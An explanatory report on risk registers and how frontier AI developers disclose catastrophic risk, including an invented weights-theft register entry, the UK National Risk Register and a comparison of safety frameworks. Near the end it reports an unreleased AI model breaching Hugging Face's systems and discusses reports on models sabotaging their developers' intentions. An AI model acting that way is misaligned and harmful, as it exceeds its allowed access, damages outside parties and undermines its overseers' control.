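# Published Risk Registers and Risk Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers

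## What is a risk register?

A risk register is a list of the risks that an organisation faces. Each entry describes something that could go wrong, rates its likelihood and severity, and lists the safeguards against it, the person responsible for it and the next action. Hospitals, banks, construction firms and government departments routinely keep registers. Some governments publish theirs, but most companies do not.

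Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, warn that their own systems could contribute to catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. This gives outsiders an unusual reason to want to read a risk register from these companies. It would show which harms a company takes seriously, how likely it thinks each one is, what it is doing about them and who is responsible for that work. Developers publish assessments of these risks in other formats, but it is hard to judge what those formats leave out without knowing what an ordinary register contains.

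### Rating a risk

The usual starting point is *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for organisations of any size and sector. It provides guidance and is not intended for certification, so a company's claim to follow it does not mean that the company has been certified against it.

The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect can be good or bad, so a register can list opportunities as well as threats. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is the main guide in the IR 8286 series on cybersecurity risk registers, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its sample register lists the chance to hire a famous technologist one row above an attack that tricks staff into letting intruders in.

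The "objectives" in the ISO definition are the organisation's own. Safety engineers define risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares the two definitions and chooses the safety one for AI. The two can give very different results. If a thief copies an AI model and uses it to attack a hospital, the developer might lose very little money, so the risk could be small under the ISO definition, but it is large under the safety definition.

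Likelihood is the chance that something happens. ISO's definition covers both measured frequencies and expert judgement, expressed in numbers or words. Impact is the size of the consequences if it happens. Quinn and colleagues call the combination of the two "exposure". When both are numbers, exposure is the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance each year of losing $5 million is an exposure of $500,000 a year. When they are words, organisations use a risk matrix, which is convenient but has known faults. It is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of impact along the other and a rating in each cell.

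Most registers record the level of a risk before and after safeguards. Inherent risk is the level that would exist if the organisation did nothing about it, and residual risk is the level that remains once safeguards are in place. Inherent risk is somewhat hypothetical because almost every organisation already has some safeguards, so Quinn and colleagues mostly work with "current risk", the level at the time of assessment. Some registers also include a target, which is the residual level the organisation would accept.

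### How the cycle runs

The NIST guide divides risk management into six repeating steps: set the context, identify the risks, analyse them, rank them, respond to them, then monitor and adjust. ISO 31000 follows much the same order.

The board or the most senior executives set the context by deciding the risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk they are willing to take in pursuit of their objectives. Managers then turn the appetite into a risk tolerance, which is narrower and can be checked. In NIST's example, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that it never goes down for more than five minutes during core hours.

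Staff then identify risks, and a useful entry describes a scenario. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse. In NIST's better version, a hurricane pushes a storm surge into the data centre, damaging critical file servers and causing the business to lose revenue. A cybersecurity scenario like this includes a source, an event, a weakness, an asset and a harm. Identifying risks is difficult for AI developers because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

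Risk analysis assigns each scenario a likelihood and an impact. Quinn and colleagues prefer numbers to words where the data allow, and give the example of an imaginary organisation with about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. Such a figure is much harder to dismiss than a rating of "high". But it requires a record of past losses, or something close to one, and hardly any exists for the events that worry AI developers most. Estimates for those events rely on judgement instead, which is prone to the distortions the guide lists: overconfidence, groupthink, chasing the latest trend, and giving too much weight to whatever comes readily to mind.

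The estimates then give a ranking. In NIST's sample register, ransomware that knocks out the financial systems scores 0.9 for likelihood and 0.9 for impact, which makes an exposure of roughly 80% and a rating of high. A PC stolen from the reception area scores 0.75 and 0.1, so 7.5% and low. (These percentages are scores. Nobody is claiming an 80% chance of anything.)

The organisation uses the rating to choose among four treatments. It can accept a risk, as the imaginary organisation does with the stolen PC, on which it spends nothing. It can mitigate the risk, as the same organisation does when it spends $3.7 million on dividing up its internal network and improving its backups to protect against ransomware. It can transfer part of the cost, usually to an insurer. Or it can avoid the risk by making the event impossible, which for an AI developer might mean not training or not releasing a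 model. Ziosi and colleagues exclude acceptance and transfer from their account of AI risk mitigation because neither reduces harm. That seems right for the risks discussed here, because an insurance payout reimburses the company but doesn't help anyone else the event hurt.

Every entry needs a risk owner, a named person who is accountable for the risk and has the authority to act on it. This authority is easy to overlook, but an owner who cannot spend money or stop a project can only monitor the risk.

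Regular review keeps the register up to date. Risk owners track indicators that change before harm occurs, such as a rise in outsiders scanning the network, and keep tracking risks the organisation has accepted. When an indicator nears the tolerance, the owner reassesses the rating and may add safeguards. If the residual risk stays above the tolerance, the matter goes to senior management, and the most serious risks go to the board.

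### From many registers to one

A large organisation has dozens of registers, one for each system or department, and a board cannot read them all. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), the companion NIST guide, explains how to merge them.

To merge risk registers, risk managers first gather every entry in one place and give each an identifier that leads back to its source, so that risk 1 from System A becomes A-1. Then they normalise the entries, or put them on a common scale, because without this step the merged list is close to meaningless. One department may rate its risks high, medium and low while another uses 1, 2 and 3, and a "high" in one unit may describe the same exposure as a "moderate" in another.

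Then they look for duplicates. Suppose one department has recorded the theft of business plans, another the theft of patient records, and a third the theft of employees' financial details. The business unit's manager can merge these into a single entry about an outsider using malicious code to steal sensitive documents. The guide adds that the merged entry must still describe the type of information, since each type has its own likelihood and impact. If two departments mitigated the same risk and one accepted it, the merged register should show both responses, and somebody should find out why they differ.

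The enterprise risk register lists risks from across the whole organisation, including cybersecurity, financial, legal and staffing risks. Senior staff then choose the most important entries for a risk profile, a short ranked list for top executives. Each stage makes the information easier to read but removes some detail, so Quinn and colleagues want managers to keep access to the original entries. They also warn against relying on registers to report an attack in progress, which should go to the incident response team immediately.

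### A worked entry: theft of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that training sets inside an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's filters and monitoring. The closest entry to this risk in NIST's sample enterprise register is the disclosure of a company's intellectual property through an employee's error or malice. It ranks second of ten, with a medium likelihood and a high impact on the company's reputation and mission, and the chief information security officer is responsible for it.

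Here is how an AI developer might write the entry. Every figure, date and detail is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and category | SEC-014, information security |
| Scenario | A group working for a foreign state steals an engineer's login, reaches the servers that hold the weights of the company's best model, and copies them out |
| Inherent risk | 30% a year; high impact (a $2 billion loss to the company, plus whatever the thieves do with the model); rating: critical |
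| Response | Mitigate, at $12 million a year |
| Safeguards | Physical security keys for logging in; approval by two people for any access to weights; a cap on how fast data can leave the servers |
| Residual risk | 2% a year; high impact; rating: medium |
| Target | 1% a year |
| Owner | Head of security |
| Next action | By 30 June, move the weights to servers that keep them encrypted while the model runs |
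| Status | Open; next review in three months |

The ratings come from the company's risk matrix, which is also invented:

| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 25% a year | Medium | High | Critical |
| 5% to 25% a year | Low | Medium | High |
| Below 5% a year | Low | Low | Medium |

To get from 30% to 2%, the security team splits the theft into stages and estimates the chance of each one, given that the thieves have got through the stage before. Without safeguards, there is a 50% chance that a capable group makes a serious attempt in a given year, an 80% chance that it gets a login, a 75% chance that the login leads to the weights, and no obstacle at all to copying them:

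$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 \times 1.0 = 0.30$$

Each safeguard acts on one stage. Security keys halve the chance of a stolen login, to 40%. Two-person approval cuts the chance of reaching the weights to 25%. The cap on outgoing data stretches the copying from hours to weeks, which gives the monitoring team time to notice, and brings the last figure down to 40%:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

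The expected loss to the company falls from $600 million a year to $40 million, a reduction far larger than the $12 million cost. The rating drops from critical to medium only because theft becomes less likely. The impact stays the same because nobody can recall stolen weights. Backups against ransomware, by contrast, reduce the harm from an attack but may not make one less likely. The entry stays open with a next action because the 2% likelihood is still above the 1% target.

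How much should anyone trust the 2%? ISO attaches a note to its definition of a control, the standard's word for a safeguard, that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume. Here the weak spot is an insider. Suppose that in one attempt out of ten the thieves have help from an engineer who already has a key and can talk a colleague into approving the access. The login and approval safeguards then fail together, and the chance of theft in such a case is 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.4, or 20%. Averaged over all cases, the residual risk becomes

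$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.038$$

or 3.8%, nearly double the figure in the register. The rating doesn't budge, because 3.8% is in the same band as 2%. A reader who saw only the word "medium" could not tell the two situations apart, and neither could the board.

The $2 billion in the money column counts only the company's loss. NIST's sample enterprise register has impact columns for finances, reputation and mission, but none for harm to people outside the organization. The mission column may cover such harm for a public agency, since protecting the public is often its mission, but the connection is looser for a company. An AI developer that wanted its register to address catastrophic risk would have to add a column for harm to outsiders.

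### Why registers stay private

Inside the company, the entry makes a named person responsible for the risk and helps people track changes in it. If the next review puts the residual likelihood at 6%, the head of security has to explain whether the attackers got better, a safeguard failed, the first estimate was wrong, or something else happened. NIST's sample risk profile shows the previous rating next to the current one so that people can see such changes. Quinn and colleagues stress that a register is meant to help people make decisions, and that keeping lists is not the goal.

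The details that make the entry useful inside the company also make it dangerous to publish. An attacker who read SEC-014 would learn which safeguards to prepare for, and that the weights are unencrypted on running servers until 30 June. A competitor would learn what the company spends on security. According to the main NIST guide, leaders have to balance "properly informing stakeholders and overseers" against protecting sensitive information from competitors and adversaries. Lawyers also worry that a written record that the company knew of a risk and accepted part of it would be good evidence for anyone who later sued. Staff who expect the public to read their entries will probably write blander ones, which could make the register less useful as a working tool.

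Companies disclose some risks, and firms listed on US stock exchanges describe theirs to investors in annual filings, but very few publish the register itself. They usually publish a summary of it, and the register is already a summary. NIST suggests keeping the assumptions and reasoning behind each entry in a separate "risk detail record", which in the worked example would contain the four-stage calculation. The risk profile then includes only the register's top entries. Published versions tend to leave out the owners, the costs, the gaps in the safeguards and the next actions, and to replace numbers with bands or adjectives.

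After this process, SEC-014 might read, "Theft of model weights is a significant risk, and we maintain layered safeguards against it." That sentence is true, but it would be just as true if the residual likelihood were 20%. Wording like this, which would fit almost any firm, is called boilerplate. It omits the details an outsider would need to hold the company accountable.

### What AI developers publish instead

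Standards for AI risk management exist, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they mainly address narrow systems, built for one task, and that the safety practices now emerging at frontier developers do not fully line up with established risk management. Developers have mostly designed their own documents:

- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks, usually with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that call for stronger safeguards.
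- A system card is the document that a developer releases with one model to report its tests, limits and safeguards.
- A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a developer's models and safeguards together.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

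## How do governments publish risk registers?

The UK government has published a register of national emergencies since August 2008, so it has far more experience of doing so than any AI company. Its National Risk Register covers events that could disrupt the whole country, such as pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Officials derive it from a classified document that they use for their own planning, so comparing the two versions shows how a working register changes before publication.

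### From a secret assessment to a public one

The classified document is the National Security Risk Assessment. The department responsible for a subject owns the risks in it, and estimates how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Experts from universities, industry and charities then challenge the estimates. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) reports that the assessment finished in autumn 2022 used 25,000 pieces of data.

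For its first fifteen years the public version was much vaguer than the classified one. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), for instance, explains that officials plotted most natural hazards individually but grouped many attacks under headings such as "terrorist attacks on crowded places". The 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure, content and method of the classified assessment. It described 89 risks, and officials left information out only where they had a specific reason, usually national security or commercial confidentiality. The government calls this approach "transparent by default".

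The next edition came out in January 2025, after the government had stopped reassessing every risk on one fixed cycle and begun updating each as the evidence changed. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes a useful table of changes since 2023. It shows that the likelihood score for disruption to global oil trade routes rose from 2 to 3, that the score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, and that the entry on malicious drones no longer has a matrix. The table doesn't give reasons for any of these changes.

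The UK Government published the newest edition of its register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported seven additions, and the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes them: interference in democracy, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a widespread digital failure, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

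### How the UK rates a risk

Officials rate each risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after discarding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The likelihood score is therefore the chance of a flood that bad, not of floods in general.

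Likelihood and impact each get a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the measures used in the impact score.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

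Departments assess seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, people's behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results into one impact score. They mainly count harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

Each likelihood band begins at about five times the level of the one below it. A scale like this lets a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-four event fit on the same chart, but its top bands group very different risks together. A scenario that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 200,000 both score 5 for deaths. The top likelihood band starts at 25%, which counts as "unlikely" in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, and runs to "almost certain". People interpret such words very differently, so it helps that the register also prints the percentages.

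Attacks need a different method because past frequencies are a poor guide to what an enemy will do next. Departments assess attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn the result into a percentage. In the intelligence vocabulary, "remote chance" covers everything from 0% to 5%. The register splits that range into three scores, so someone has to make a finer judgement than the phrase expresses.

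The two kinds of risk also have different time limits. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years, but the chance of an attack over two, because malicious threats change faster. The register then puts both on the same matrix and describes the likelihoods as comparable. They are comparable only to a reader who remembers the time limits. Suppose a flood and a cyber attack both score 4. If the chance is the same every year, the flood has a 1% to 5.6% chance of happening in any one year:

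$$1-(1-0.05)^{1/5} \approx 0.010 \qquad 1-(1-0.25)^{1/5} \approx 0.056$$

The same calculation over two years gives the cyber attack a 2.5% to 13.4% chance per year. That makes it well over twice as likely as the other risk, though both are in the same column.

Officials also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the score. The page for each risk shows this as lines extending from a dot, and a longer line means the true position could be further from the dot. The combined matrix, which is the part most people will look at, leaves out these lines and shows each risk only as a number in a box.

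Officials publish less detail about the most sensitive risks, grouping them by theme and plotting each group at the average of its members' scores. This protects secrets but makes the matrix less accurate, because each step up the scale multiplies the likelihood instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose a group contains two attacks, one with a 0.6% chance and the other with a 15% chance. Their scores are 2 and 4, so the group appears at 3, the band for 1% to 5%. But the average of the two percentages is 7.8%, which belongs in band 4, and the chance that at least one of the attacks happens is about 15%. A reader of the published matrix would underestimate the danger and couldn't discover the mistake.

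Compared with the ordinary register entry described earlier, a published national entry is strong on the scenario and the rating but weaker on what the organisation is doing. Each entry lists capabilities that a response might need, such as specialist medical teams, but the list does not show whether the country has them.

### Where AI fits

Tech Monitor reported that the 2023 edition of the register was the first to feature AI. AI appeared in a short passage on "chronic" risks, the government's term for problems that do their damage gradually, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. That year, officials removed chronic risks from the matrix and kept it for "acute" risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. AI has therefore never had a likelihood or impact score in the register.

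AI has an entry in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 long-running risks. The analysis uses workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks affect one another, on the grounds that ordinary probability estimates work less well for such broad and persistent problems. The AI entry concentrates on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud and cyber attacks, and lists examples of mitigation, such as testing by the government's AI Security Institute. It has no score or worst-case scenario. Ministers plan to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029, so the 2025 description of AI could stay in use for about four years.

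Leaving out probabilities makes sense for something like job losses, which have no start date, but less sense for the AI risks that most resemble emergencies. The map in the AI entry links AI to cyber attacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with a note that people may use frontier AI to design bioweapons. Both kinds of attack have scores in the main register. Since 2026, departments have had to provide evidence at every update of how AI and other chronic risks affect the acute ones. Those scores therefore presumably include some of the risk from AI already, but nobody outside government can tell how much.

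In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a reply republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not promise to include them, but pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that already has such scenarios. He gave no ratings from that register. None of the seven risks added in July concerns loss of control.

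### What other countries publish

Switzerland publishes more than the UK about individual hazards. The Federal Office for Civil Protection covered 44 of them in the 2020 edition of its national risk analysis, and it releases a file on each one with scenarios at three levels of severity. For accidents and natural hazards, the office estimates how often the event would happen and the total damage in Swiss francs. For deliberate attacks, it gives a plausibility rating on a separate chart. Separating the two groups avoids the British problem of comparing two-year and five-year odds, but it means that a reader can't directly rank a terrorist attack against a flood.

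In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes carries out the national risk analysis for the government. The 2022 edition includes scenarios rated for likelihood and impact. The main difference from Britain is that the people who write the analysis do not work for the departments responsible for the risks, though a minister can still decide what to do about the findings.

The United States has published much less about attacks. In 2011, the Department of Homeland Security released a short unclassified summary of its Strategic National Risk Assessment, which listed the types of event considered but left the numerical estimates in the classified version. The government has published detailed estimates for natural hazards, however. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index estimates each county's annual loss in dollars from 18 hazards, including tornadoes and wildfires.

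Governments seem willing to publish figures on weather risks but reluctant to publish them on threats from adversaries. That is understandable, since adversaries can read the register and use what it reveals. Many of the catastrophic risks that AI developers assess involve deliberate misuse or theft, and even fairly open governments withhold details about risks of that kind.

### The fight over the NHS register

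The National Risk Register depends on officials writing one document for themselves and another for the public. Between 2010 and 2012, there was a dispute in Britain over a request for an internal risk register. *Ministerial veto on disclosure of the Department of Health's Transition Risk Register* (2012), by the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the fullest account. The Commissioner enforces the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to information held by public bodies.

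In July 2010 the government announced a large reorganisation of the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The Department of Health kept a Transition Risk Register for the change, and on 29 November John Healey, an opposition MP and former minister, asked to see it. The department refused. In February 2011 Nicholas Cecil, a journalist at the *Evening Standard*, asked for the department's Strategic Risk Register, and the department refused this request too. Both complained to the Commissioner.

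The department relied on an exemption for information about the development of government policy. The exemption is qualified, so it protects a document only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. In November 2011 the Commissioner decided that the exemption covered both registers and that the arguments were finely balanced, but that the department should publish the registers. The department appealed to a tribunal.

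By then the timing mattered as much as the principle, because Parliament was already debating the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 7th December 2011* (2011), a House of Lords transcript, records a warning that a decision in March or April would have little point, since the bill would probably have passed. That is almost what happened. The tribunal heard the case in early March 2012, announced its decision on 9 March and gave its written reasons on 5 April. The bill became law on 27 March.

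The tribunal unanimously let the department keep the Strategic Risk Register private but ordered it to release the Transition Risk Register. The tribunal reasoned that publishing the transition register would have informed the debate at a time of great public concern, whether by reassuring people or by showing that they were right to worry.

The department could have appealed again, but only on a point of law, and it told the law firm Pinsent Masons, which reported on the case, that it did not expect an appeal to keep the register private. Instead, the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, used a ministerial veto on 8 May. The Act allowed a cabinet minister to overrule the Commissioner by certifying, on reasonable grounds, that the department had not broken its duty to release information.

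The main argument for the veto was that staff write blander entries when they expect the public to read them, which lawyers call the "chilling effect". The entries they may soften include the ways a minister's favourite policy could fail, and ministers who never see these make worse decisions. Lansley also argued that officials need a "safe space" to discuss policy, that publication would lead to sensational coverage, and that the case was exceptional. Two days later the government repeated the case for private discussion to the Lords, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 10th May 2012* (2012).

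The Commissioner and the tribunal both accepted the need for a safe space but rejected the evidence for a chilling effect. Lord O'Donnell, the former head of the civil service, had told the tribunal that he expected one, but the tribunal found no sign of it. Researchers at University College London had found little evidence that freedom of information requests made officials less frank. Public bodies had already released other registers, including one on the expansion of Heathrow Airport, without the damage that Lansley predicted. The tribunal also dismissed the claim that publication would make the risks more likely or distract policymakers, calling it "conjecture of what might happen if there was routine disclosure of risk registers".

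Baroness Thornton had made a similar point in the Lords in January 2012. She noted that London's strategic health body had willingly released its own register on the same bill, and asked how the national one differed, apart from its size (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2012).

The tribunal had the stronger argument, though the evidence on its side was not strong either. Officials leave no trace when they decide not to write something, so there would be no visible damage whether or not they had become more guarded. A proper test would compare the entries officials write when they expect secrecy with those they write when they expect publication. The Commissioner's report does not mention any such comparison. The examples do show that occasional releases, decided case by case, did not stop departments from keeping registers. They are weaker evidence about a rule that every register must be public.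 The Commissioner was not asking for such a rule, and accepted that departments can properly withhold some registers. AI developers face a related choice when they decide which parts of a risk report to redact.

The register's contents make the veto look odder. The BBC's *NHS risk register veto 'unjustified'* reported that a leaked draft from 2010 included warnings that the cost of care by family doctors could rise and that ministers could lose financial control of the NHS. These warnings were embarrassing, but critics could have raised the same concerns without seeing the draft. The tribunal, which had read the register, thought it contained the sort of risks one would expect a competent department to identify.

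The Commissioner reported to Parliament that the case met none of the government's own criteria for an exceptional veto, which concerned protecting cabinet government and ministers' collective responsibility. The veto stood, and Healey did not get the document even though he had won before both the regulator and the tribunal.

### Did the register help with COVID-19?

COVID-19 tested the openly published kind of register. British officials had treated a pandemic as one of the most serious risks to the country for years before 2020, but the worst-case scenario in every edition before 2023 was an illness like influenza. The 2017 edition suggested that pandemic influenza could give symptoms to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, in which several thousand people might fall ill and up to 100 might die. COVID-19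 was an emerging infectious disease, but it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, which is within the range given for pandemic influenza.

The government's defence, in the 2023 edition, is that a new respiratory disease would probably share many features with influenza, so a plan for one would largely work for the other. This is partly true, since hospitals fill up and staff fall ill in both cases. But planners prepare for the scenario as it is worded, and those planning for influenza concentrated on coping with a disease that would spread whatever the government did. They gave little thought to stopping it through mass testing, contact tracing or restrictions on movement. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in July 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

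The published register also lacked the information that might have caused alarm. In October 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of an influenza pandemic, and found that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe one. It did not publish the report until October 2020. Readers of the register could see that a pandemic was likely and harmful enough to top the matrix, but only insiders knew that the country was not ready for a severe one. If the government had published the findings in 2017, hospitals, care homes and MPs could at least have asked what it was doing about them.

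A House of Lords committee examined the whole system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, and criticised the government's approach as too centralised and too secretive. It argued that officials should publish risk information unless they had a good reason not to. It thought that a two-year horizon was too short, and that a system centred on separate emergencies dealt poorly with slow-moving risks, risks that trigger one another, and very unlikely but extremely severe events. It wanted a new office for preparedness, led by a chief risk officer, to take charge.

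The 2023 edition cites the committee's inquiry and a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering as influences on its new method. Officials extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards, declassified more information, and replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario. The new approach to pandemics covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to a progress report on the government's resilience plan (UK Government, 2026). The government did not create the proposed office, and responsibility stayed in the Cabinet Office. Treating chronic risks separately answered one criticism but arguably strengthened another, because it moved AI and climate change further from the floods and attacks that they may cause.

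It is hard to know how much publication contributed to these reforms. The pandemic and the inquiries that followed would have pressured the government even if the register had been secret. Publication did let outsiders compare the old scenario with what happened, and it still lets them track ratings between editions. In the 2025 edition, the oil disruption scenario had a 1% to 5% likelihood, and by July 2026 the government was attributing higher energy costs partly to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for oil from the Persian Gulf. One such event does not prove the estimate wrong, especially since the closure may not match the scenario officials scored.

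The entry on water supplies is more troubling. The failure of water infrastructure had the lowest impact rating, "minor", in 2023 and 2025, but the highest, "catastrophic", in 2026. Officials raised the rating because further analysis led them to conclude that the effects on essential services would be far worse than they had thought. For nearly three years, any hospital or business that used the register to set its priorities therefore had a reason to put water near the bottom.

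## What do frontier AI developers publish about their risks?

Several American AI companies publish long documents about the catastrophic risks of their models, and one of them, Anthropic, rates those risks publicly. Chinese developers publish much less. No leading developer seems to publish a risk register in the strict sense, with a rating, an owner and a next action for every entry.

### How the practice began

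In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. No AI developer had published a safety framework before. The policy required Anthropic to strengthen its protections or pause if a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" on how the company would track, evaluate and forecast catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023).

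Governments then asked other companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported its progress a few days before the Paris summit. The first item it listed under frontier risk was its Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months before the Seoul summit, so the commitment mostly confirmed what OpenAI was already doing.

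The commitments were voluntary, and many signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Eight of the twenty signatories therefore had none ten months after the deadline. Two of the eight, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, did not have a full framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded them in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

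The published frameworks differ in what they commit companies to. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe how the company protects model weights. Only nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. Seven commit the company to tests that draw out everything a model can do. Thresholds mean little without such tests, because a badly run test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

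In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. In exchange it promised to disclose more, through a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund assessed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They disliked the loss of the pause commitment at first, but warmed to the new policy partly because the two documents would give outsiders more information.

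Anthropic published its first company-wide risk report in February 2026, after practising with narrower ones. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk that models already in use would act against their developer's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". In early February 2026, shortly before the company-wide report, Anthropic published a similar report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6.

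### What each company publishes

The table shows the main documents as of early December 2026. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may miss recent changes because they rely on METR's December 2025 comparison of the companies' frameworks and on evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June 2026. "Misalignment" means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Document | Scope | Frequency | Internal-only models | Overall rating of risk | External review |
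|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Rules on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment | Nine versions since September 2023 | Yes, if they add significant risk | None | Yearly check on procedure |
| Anthropic: Risk Report (August 2026) | The same risks, across the company's models | Every three to six months | Yes | One for each threat model, such as "low" for misalignment | METR reviewed one section |
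| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap | Goals on security, alignment, safeguards and policy | Updated as goals change | Not tied to particular models | None | Anthropic judges its own progress |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Second version; OpenAI is rewriting it | Yes, at the highest threshold | None; it sets capability levels | Internal advisory group |
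| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | At least three versions | Yes | None | No independent audit |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons; loss of control added later | Updated by June 2026 | Yes, during development | None | No audit mechanism |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, loss of control | Updated by June 2026 | No condition for halting development | None | Stated intentions on oversight |
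| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek: no framework | None | None | None | None | None |
| System cards (most developers) | One model's tests, limits and safeguards | Usually with each major release | Usually not | None for the company | Some outside testing |
| Misuse reports (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Cases of people abusing released models | OpenAI regularly; Anthropic's latest is from September 2026 | No | None | Self-reported |

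Frameworks can change within months, so it helps to check the version number before citing one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) logs each revision and publishes marked-up copies of most of them, so readers can work out which rules applied on a given day. Most of the edits are small, but version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which matters when comparing a rating from February with one from August.

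OpenAI has moved more slowly. In August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September.

The column on internal-only models has become much more important this year. A system card normally comes with a release, so outsiders learn nothing from it about a model that the company keeps for itself. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on unreleased models, including one called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff already used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release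 it. In July, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

METR is the outside body that appears most often in the last column. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of the August edition for METR. Outsiders also test individual models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and Anthropic lists the British and American governments' AI testing institutes among the organisations that have evaluated its models.

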